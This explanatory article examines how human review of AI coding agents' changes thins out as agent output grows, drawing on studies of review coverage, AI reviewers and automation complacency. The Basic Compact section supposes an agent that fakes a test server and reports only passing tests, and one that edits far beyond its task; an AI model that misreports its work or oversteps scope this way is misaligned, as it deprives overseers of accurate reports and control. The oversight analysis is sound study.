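# How human oversight erodes when AI becomes a working member of engineering teams

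## What overseeing an AI team member involves

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, runs commands and tests, and proposes or makes changes with little step-by-step instruction. Many engineering teams now give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, while the people on the team remain responsible for the result. Someone therefore has to catch and correct the agent's mistakes before they do harm. Most teams do this through code review, in which one person reads another's change before it joins the shared code. Programmers developed code review to check one another's work, long before coding agents existed.

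Earlier AI tools for code completion suggested the next line or few lines, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion while typing. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) contrasts a passive assistant, which responds to a prompt, with an active agent, which "holds its own thread of control" and decides what to do and when. A programmer who used to judge every line may now see only the request and the finished change.

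The shift was quick. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, date mainstream use to the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025, and a marked gain in reliability to that November. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, the main public host for shared code, for the traces that agents leave, and estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% of them had adopted one. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, gathered 932,791 pull requests from just five agents. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase.)

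More recently, Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents on GitHub, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 public pull requests, in data as of 1 December 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) put the share at 21% at the end of October. The difference probably reflects sampling more than any decline in agent use, and both figures are lower bounds because agent-written code can also go in unmarked. The best available figure for company code is developers' own guess. In the survey reported in DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organisations said AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in the first quarter.

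### From request to release

An engineer at an online shop might want the checkout to try again, instead of failing, when the payment company's server is slow to answer. The engineer records this as an issue, an entry in the project's list of work. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes what happens when an engineer assigns an issue like this to the cloud agent. The agent creates a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits affect nobody else. Working in a temporary environment behind a firewall, it edits files, runs tests, and scans the new code for security weaknesses and leaked passwords. Then it opens a pull request and describes what it changed. It cannot push to the project's main branch, and each change it saves links to a log of the session, so a reviewer can see how the change was made.

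The project's automated tests run next, and a reviewer reads the diff, the line-by-line list of additions and deletions. The reviewer can approve the change, edit the branch directly, or ask for changes in a comment, which the agent then works through. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the agent requests a review from the engineer who gave it the task when it finishes. Where a project requires approvals, that engineer's approval does not count, so another reviewer has to approve the change. After approval, someone merges the change, and the team later releases it to customers. From then on, monitoring the live system is the only remaining check for mistakes that could affect them.

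Engineers who run an agent in a terminal on their own machine can also step in while it works. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, asks permission before it changes files or runs potentially dangerous commands. Users can waive these prompts, and those who run it in autopilot mode typically do.

Human review coverage is the share of pull requests that at least one person other than the author reviews. A substantive review is a human review that contains a written comment. Comments are an imperfect sign of careful review, because a careful reviewer sometimes has nothing to add, but an approval without comment looks the same on the record whether the review took an hour or four seconds. An escaped error is one that passes every check before release and reaches the running system or the finished product.

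Administrators can switch off several of the human steps in this route. By default, a person must click a button before the project's test workflows run on the agent's changes, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting in March that removes this step, explaining that waiting for the click slows down the work. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a larger change in September, which lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen parts of the code. But if a project requires only one approval and turns the feature on, a change can meet that requirement without any human having read it. The application card advises customers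 to use the AI reviewer to supplement human reviews, never to replace them.

Developers want to keep the final decision on whether a change ships. Ververs and colleagues asked 171 people who use coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks, and 86% gave the final judgment that a change is ready to ship wholly or mainly to the human. For reviewing a change for gaps and risks, 36% chose the human, 36% the agent and 28% both about equally. Two thirds would leave implementation, and checking with tests, to the agent. Under this division of work, a human approves the change but the agent does much of the checking. One respondent described a possible result: "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". The respondents came through LinkedIn groups and personal contacts, most of them from Germany, and they were stating a preference, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion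 and don't show what reviewers actually do.

### What working together requires

Supervising capable machines was a problem before coding agents existed, and much of the thinking about it comes from aircraft cockpits and other settings where mistakes have serious consequences. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to blaming "human error" when a person and a machine performed badly together. They wrote that many such pairings worked at all only because the people made up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. They asked designers to build in two properties from the start: observability, which lets users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability, which lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. Coactive design, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other, later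 built on both.

Two years later, Woods returned to the question with Gary Klein, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). They studied joint activity, in which several parties coordinate and each depends on what the others do. They arrived at four requirements by studying how people manage this, and the shop's checkout shows what a coding agent would have to do to meet each one.

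The Basic Compact is the usually unspoken agreement to work together, keep the others informed and repair misunderstandings. Team members have to keep renewing it, and anyone who intends to drop out of the work has to tell the others. If the agent cannot reach the payment company's test server, it should tell the team plainly that nobody has tried the retry against the real service. If it instead writes a stand-in server that always answers correctly, and reports only that all tests pass, the reviewer cannot know that part of the job was not done. GitHub's agent may use the pull request description to list resources it could not reach, a built-in behavior that meets a small part of the Compact.

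Mutual predictability means each party can anticipate what the others will do well enough to plan around it. The engineer who asked for a retry expects perhaps thirty new lines in one file. If the agent also upgrades the networking library across forty other files, it disrupts people's plans even if every edit is correct, because the reviewer had set aside ten minutes and a colleague was halfway through changing some of the same files. Klein and colleagues noted the irony that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable.

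Halfway through the task, the shop decides to switch payment companies. The engineer now needs directability, the ability to assess and change another party's actions as conditions and priorities change. The engineer has to find the running session, see how far it has got, and stop it or redirect it to the new company's system. A comment that the agent will read only after its run ends does not help much.

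Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Everyone on the shop's team remembers the week when customers paid twice because the payment company treats a repeated request as a new purchase unless it carries the same reference number, but nobody wrote this down. An agent that doesn't know this may well add a retry that charges people twice, and the code will look ordinary. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) says that agents fill such gaps with what they learned in training, not with what the team has in mind. The gaps do the most harm when neither side knows about them.

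People who have worked together for a long time can predict one another and share common ground. Klein and colleagues noted that bureaucracies with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of this shared experience. A cloud agent whose whole working environment disappears after each session is an extreme case of turnover, and the instruction files, permission settings and review rules that teams write for agents are such procedures.

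The ten challenges break the requirements down into things a machine would have to be able to do:

1. enter into a Basic Compact and help to maintain common ground
2. model the other participants' intentions and actions
3. be predictable to them, and predict them in turn
4. take direction
5. make its own status and intentions obvious
6. interpret other participants' signals of status and intention
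7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. plan collaboratively, treating every plan as open to revision
9. help to manage the team's attention
10. help to keep the costs of coordination down

The tenth challenge bears directly on oversight. Klein and colleagues warned that the time spent on signalling, monitoring and explaining can get out of hand. A reviewer who has to dig through pages of session log to learn why one line changed will be tempted to stop checking.

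### Teammate or tool

Klein and colleagues did not expect any machine to meet all ten. They wrote that no automation that existed then or was on the horizon could enter fully into the rich forms of Basic Compact that people use among themselves. At most, they foresaw an agent that might join a team as a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating what others need.

Whether today's agents have got beyond that is disputed. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the question by giving pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent built its own feature and could message the other, and the two features touched the same or interdependent code. Pairs running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features alone. The agents left direct questions unanswered, broke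 explicit promises and held wrong expectations about what their partner was doing. Much stronger models have since replaced these, and the pairs contained no people, so the 25% figure does not measure how well current agents, or teams that include people, work together. The failures are still the kinds that the 2004 list would lead an observer to look for.

Some critics hold that better performance would not make an AI system a team member. *Acting with AI* (2026) bases this argument on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity. In that account, participants each intend that they act together, fit their plans to one another's, respond to each other, stay committed, and all know this about one another. *Acting with AI* argues that current AI systems lack such intentions and commitments, and that they produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Oren Etzioni,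 an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM that even calling AI a "partner" is a mistake, because the word anthropomorphises it.

Software engineering research has been moving the other way. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes a recent shift from viewing agents as isolated coding tools to treating them as team members, though it reserves the term "engineer" for agents that collaborate and handle much more than code. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about military systems, takes a middle position modelled on teams of people and animals. It argues that the human handler should regard the machine as a teammate, whatever it really is, because using something so opaque as a mere tool is risky. Under this model, the handler stays in charge and bears the responsibility.

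There is little evidence about whether "tool" or "teammate" serves people better, and *What's in a Name?* (2026) observes that use of "teammate" has grown faster than that evidence. The closest study of real work so far is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), for which Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a large technology company that had placed an agent in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. One interviewee described a bystander effect. When someone asked for help in the chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and stayed silent, and the person got no help. Qadri and colleagues conclude that both words mislead, because "tool" hides that the agent takes initiative and makes judgments, while "teammate" blurs accountability, which among people relies on shame and reputation. The study covers only one company's agent,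 and some of the co-authors built it, although separate researchers ran the interviews.

Their conclusion suits oversight because a team that thinks of its agent as a tool tends to underestimate how much it does unasked, while a team that thinks of it as a colleague may wait for warnings that never come. People have to fulfil any part of the Compact that the agent does not. They can also use the 2004 theory without settling the dispute. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, turned joint activity theory into a questionnaire about how cooperative an agent seems to the person working with it. In three studies with 409 participants, the questionnaire distinguished better partners from worse ones.

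### Examined, noticed, corrected in time

Back at the shop, the retry that charges customers twice has reached review. For the review to do its job, somebody has to examine the lines in question, notice that the reference number is missing, and get the change fixed before customers pay for it. For errors reaching any given check, this gives:

P(corrected) = P(examined) × P(noticed, given examined) × P(corrected in time, given noticed)

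This is an identity rather than an empirical claim, leaving aside errors that vanish by luck when someone rewrites the code. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, because nobody can notice at this check what they did not examine, or deliberately correct what they did not notice. It holds even when the factors influence one another, as they surely do. For example, a reviewer who takes on twice as many pull requests in the same afternoon raises the first factor and probably lowers the second.

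Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Say that a team's reviewers examine 90% of the errors that reach them, notice 70% of those, and get 90% of what they notice corrected in time:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.57

A year later, with agents writing much of the code, each figure has slipped:

0.68 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.27

Each of the three declines looks moderate, but together they halve the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct in time. Out of every 100 errors, 73 now get past the reviewers, up from 43. Restoring a single factor recovers only part of the loss. The share rises to 0.36 if examination returns to 0.90, to 0.38 if noticing returns to 0.70, and to 0.31 if timely correction returns to 0.90.

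The first factor is a share of errors and human review coverage is a share of pull requests, so the two can differ. If a team reviews 90% of its pull requests but the other 10% contain 30% of the errors, reviewers can examine at most 70% of the errors. The later factors depend on the requirements of joint activity. A reviewer notices the missing reference number because they know about the week of double payments, which is common ground. They can act on it in time only if the agent and the release can still be directed.

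Tests and production monitoring are also checks, each with its own terms. A test has to exercise the faulty code and fail, and someone has to respond by fixing the code instead of loosening the test. If the shop's tests lead to the correction of 60 errors in every 100 (another invented figure), 40 reach review, and the fall in the review rate from 0.57 to 0.27 raises the number that escape from 17 to 29. The rates at successive checks are seldom independent, though. An agent that wrote the retry without knowing about the reference number also wrote the tests without knowing about it, so the errors that reach the reviewer include ones the tests could not have caught. Monitoring can still detect the double charges after release, but some customers will already have paid twice, so correcting the error "in time" can then only mean correcting it before many more do.

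## How review falls behind the volume of AI-written changes

Coding agents have increased the number of changes much faster than the time people have to review them. A reviewer at the online shop who used to find four changes waiting each morning may now find eight, each longer than before. Either the changes wait, or some are approved with little or no reading.

### More code than finished software

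Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the increase in code carries through to releases. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from code completion to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their former level. Pull requests rose to 2.5 times, the number of projects worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to only 1.3 times.

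Their explanation is a model in which software passes through stages, such as writing code, assembling a pull request and preparing a release. Each stage combines the material that arrives from the stage before with the human effort available there. If AI multiplies the incoming material by A while the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

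Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when incoming material rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, doubling the incoming changes raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of changes raises it by only 26%, because the people at that stage limit output.

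These results are consistent with a review bottleneck, but they do not separate it from other causes. Releases also depend on deciding what to build and coordinating the people who build it, and the data come mostly from public projects. The model also assumes that an agent's output is useless until a human has reviewed it. A company can instead merge changes that nobody has read, in which case its output keeps rising while oversight weakens.

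### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the results using company records that cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. These conditions were close to ideal for AI, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

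Early adopters were already far more productive before they started using AI, so comparing developers who used it with those who did not would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or the mandate itself. If a developer's output rose by 30% and the colleagues' by 10%, the method would attribute roughly the remaining 20 points to AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and describe it as "staggered" when people start at different times, as they did here. It assumes that without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat in the months before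 they started using AI, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

The company approached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Using their preferred model, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the number by about 1.46, with most of the increase building up over months of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, neither significant at the usual 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

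Reviewers therefore faced more changes, and longer ones. The number of active developers had also grown, so the company's total volume of changes reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. That works out to about 2.1 times as many changes per reviewer (He et al. report 2.0, presumably from unrounded figures). Human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, and the share of changes with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

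The percentages understate what happened, because the total behind them tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company handled about 310 by the end:

| Human review received | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |

The ninefold rise in changes that no human reviewed is approximate because the volume figure uses January to April 2025 as its baseline, and the coverage figures may start from slightly different months. If 14% of changes had gone unreviewed at the start instead of 11%, the rise would be about sevenfold.

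The company's reviewers still wrote about 1.7 times as many substantive reviews as before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per person barely rose. This matches the study's finding that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while the same reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for commented reviews, and the additional changes received either approval without comment or no human review.

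Waiting times show the same thing. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took about 66 hours or more from first edit to merge, but this figure later fell. For changes that received a substantive review, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume of changes rose sharply. The company had recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

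How far the first factor fell is harder to say. The staggered comparison applies only to developers' output. The review figures are a simple before-and-after comparison for one company, where other things may also have changed. Late in the study, the company also began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If it chose harmless ones, the unread 32% would contain fewer than 32% of the errors. But some of the bare approvals may have come from people who did not read the change, in which case 68% overstates the share that people read. The decline does not seem to come from a lighter rule for agents' work, because AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month.

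### Whether quality suffered

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. Reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but pull requests of all kinds rose by 1.8 times. The study by He and colleagues also examined whether AI-written changes needed repair soon after merging. Within a week, developers who merged AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the same repository than developers who merged other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly level, though a footnote in the paper reports a drift from 91% to 85%.

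Reviewers who did look at AI-written changes seem to have engaged with them. After the mandate, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge. These figures are compatible with the overall fall in substantive review because they compare changes within the same month, while the fall occurred across months.

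He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slower one. Their measures cover short periods and miss defects, incidents and damage to maintainability. A steady merge rate is little evidence of steady quality once review has become lenient or automatic, because the standard for merging has changed. The company may also be more likely to label safer changes as AI-written. Engineers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. The shop's change, with its missing reference number, could stay in the released code for weeks and look like a success until the payment server next slows down and customers pay twice.

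### The same pressure elsewhere

Developers at a much larger company describe similar strain. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Among reviewers, 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said hurried authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

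Reviewers have taken on some work that authors used to do. In the survey, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. Reviewers also used to save time by skimming changes from colleagues whose code was usually reliable, but they can no longer tell how closely a colleague has read what the agent produced. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as they would an intern's.

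Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those under the most strain may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also did not report a clear rise in changes merged before they could give the review they wanted. At this company, the evidence points more to shallower reviews than to skipped ones.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter in open-source projects for AI research and development. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which keeps the most prolific people from dominating the results. Review was rarest for "fleet operators", the 42 contributors who merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. The review rate for their pull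 requests dropped below 30%. A few people who each run many agents may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In its open-source sample, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. Maintainers seem to have tried merging agents' work without review and then decided against it. Unlike the company's engineers, they have no quota of merges to meet.

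Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Counting the developer as the author suits oversight better, because someone who forgot to mention the reference number when asking for a retry is likely to forget it again when checking the result. GitHub's rule that this person's approval does not count guards against that.

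### When AI does the reviewing

AI reviewers are the obvious remedy for a shortage of human reviewers. They read the diff, and often the surrounding files, and post comments without anyone having to set aside time for the review. Some companies openly use them to replace human reviewers. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." At the other extreme, guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require a human to review every change.

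*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and AI reviewers, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and the humans 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. They also had to sift through roughly 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,000 human ones.

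Some of those 73,000 were still useful. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, 28.7% were wrong, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI had probably found a real problem. The models that wrote these comments are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer opened ended after its first comment, compared with about half when humans reviewed human-written code. Developers can make a change without replying, but only 24.5% of AI reviewers' opening comments on human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with 47.6% for human reviewers. Over 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect, while 31% of human comments on human-written code sought to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed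 something. Asking such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, even when the code works.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an older company study, reports better results for AI reviewers. Developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved across three projects, and most developers saw a minor improvement in code quality. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so this is a looser measure than how often developers adopt the suggestions.

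*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) also examined whole reviews, using 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It followed each project as it moved from human reviewers to language models that comment on code, and then to agents that can search the project and run tools. In 46% of the projects, AI review grew gradually, and the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per thousand changed lines to 6.0. Another 32% adopted AI reviewers quickly once agents arrived, and their time to a decision fell from 10.4 days per thousand lines to 5.9. The rest had relied heavily on the earlier language models and saw no significant change.

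Reviews involving AI led to faster decisions, but they were more likely to have "review smells", the study's term for warning signs in the process such as very large changes or long delays. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by humans alone and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from a single smell, "Review Buddies", which appears whenever the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that has one AI reviewer check every change will trigger it automatically, so the result is weak evidence that AI made reviews worse. It also cannot show that reviews caught as many errors as before, because no smell measures missed errors.

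In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started, or that several agents carried out, the agent inspected the change and posted a summary, and a human answered with one short comment. In one merged pull request that Zhong and colleagues describe, the human commented only that they had been unable to reproduce the bug but found the fix "very reasonable". This is recorded as a substantive review by a person, although the agent did most of the examining. The share of changes with a recorded human review can therefore stay high while AI takes over the work of examining them.

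AI reviewers have not clearly reduced the workload either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of those asked thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use it. AI comments also create work, because reviewers have to judge them. Of the respondents who saw such comments on a pull request, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant.

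### Errors that writer and reviewer both miss

A reviewer helps most by knowing something the author does not. An AI reviewer may run on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, or on one with similar training, and it usually reads the same files. Both therefore lack any information that the training and the files leave out.

In an invented example, an agent's code has 100 errors, of which 60 are slips the agent would recognise on a second reading and 40 come from knowledge it lacks. A reviewer built on the same model catches 90% of the slips and 5% of the other errors, or 56 in total. A second reviewer of the same kind catches only about 7 of the remaining 44, because 38 of them come from the missing knowledge. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, the second would catch 56% of the remaining errors, or about 25.

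Developers' accounts and the study of review conversations support part of this reasoning. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that AI tools miss important context in old codebases, both when writing code and when reviewing it. In large codebases, an agent may never find the approach that another project has already settled on. In the study of review conversations, developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions in which human reviewers passed on knowledge of the project, such as a class's new name, but AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions.

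But the same study also gives evidence that an agent can find things worth changing in code it has just written, as the idea of slips would predict. It includes 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Across these conversations, 30.9% of the opening comments led directly to a related change, a higher share than when AI reviewers commented on human-written code. Cursor's reviewer devoted 99% of its comments to defects, compared with 40% for AI reviewers overall, so a team that uses a different tool for review may get a different kind of check.

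These figures include only what the reviewers caught. To learn how often a writer and a reviewer miss the same thing, researchers would have to plant known errors and see which ones get past both. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

Nobody at the shop wrote down the rule about reference numbers, so an AI reviewer cannot look it up. Someone who remembers the double payments still has to read the change.

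## Why reviewers miss errors in work they do examine

A reviewer can read every line of the shop's retry code and still not notice that the reference number is missing. The reviewer may not know about the week of double payments. But even people who remember that week well can miss the omission, because it is hard to stay alert for mistakes in work that a machine usually gets right. Psychologists were studying this difficulty in control rooms and cockpits decades before coding agents existed.

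### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator supervised. Designers who thought the operator unreliable automated as much of the job as they could. The operator still had to monitor the machine and do whatever tasks the designers had not worked out how to automate.

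People do that monitoring badly. Experiments going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant can install an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators monitor a system poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some reviewers who approve work without comment may likewise not have taken in what they approved.

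Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it works properly. She called this "an impossible task" because the computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

The half-hour limit does not apply directly to code review, because a diff gives the reviewer plenty to look at and waits until the reviewer has finished. But it is still difficult to check a faster worker. An agent may spend four minutes on a change whose reasoning would take an hour to reconstruct, and a reviewer without that hour can judge only whether the code looks acceptable. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating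 for it until the process is beyond control. Code that catches an error and continues with a default value can hide a fault in much the same way.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. A reviewer who skims the retry because the agent's last thirty changes were fine is complacent. Automation bias, in its clearest form, is accepting a system's wrong output even though better evidence is available. A reviewer shows this bias if they wonder about duplicate payments, read the agent's remark that the payment company filters them out, and approve the change without opening the company's documentation, which contradicts the remark.

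*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, people with a constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with a varying one.

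When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was steady. They could therefore see the failures, but had trouble when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. An engineer who reviews a change between meetings, while running two agents in other windows, is closer to the busy pilots than to the people who only had to monitor.

In the late 1990s, *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and had to press the right button for each. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and map were always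 accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall:

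| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The middle row is the third minus the first, calculated from unrounded figures.) The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If each of the 12 events had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the students without the aid would have done better overall. Whether an imperfect aid improves the result therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do, as well as how often it makes them.

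The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. A reviewer often has to search old code or ask a colleague to find out whether the agent is wrong, so accepting its answer is more tempting. But reviewers are professionals and have more at stake than students working for course credit.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that complacency and automation bias overlap, though researchers had usually treated them separately. For example, Skitka counts the missed gauges as automation bias, but they look just as much like complacency.

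"Complacency" can also be a poor explanation. If the only evidence that a reviewer was complacent is that an error got through, the word doesn't explain the miss. Showing that someone checked too little requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Suppose a thorough reading takes half an hour longer than a quick one and catches every fault the quick one would miss. If one change in five has such a fault, thorough reading takes an average of two and a half extra hours for each additional fault it finds. If one in fifty does, it takes 25. A reviewer who reads quickly in the second case may be making a sensible choice, unless the faults could do serious harm, such as charging customers twice.

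Excessive trust does not fit Skitka's results very well either. Users underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events it did not announce. The word "complacency" also suggests a fault of character, so a manager may respond by telling people to be more careful. This would probably do little, since practice does not cure complacency and experts suffer from it too. The simulated flights suggest looking first at the person's other tasks.

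### When errors become rare

As agents improve, a smaller share of the changes that reach a reviewer will be faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

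Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these out so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw contained a cancer. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

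The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings, because nobody can raise the rate in a real clinic to 50% without the staff noticing. But the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed they were looking at real patients.

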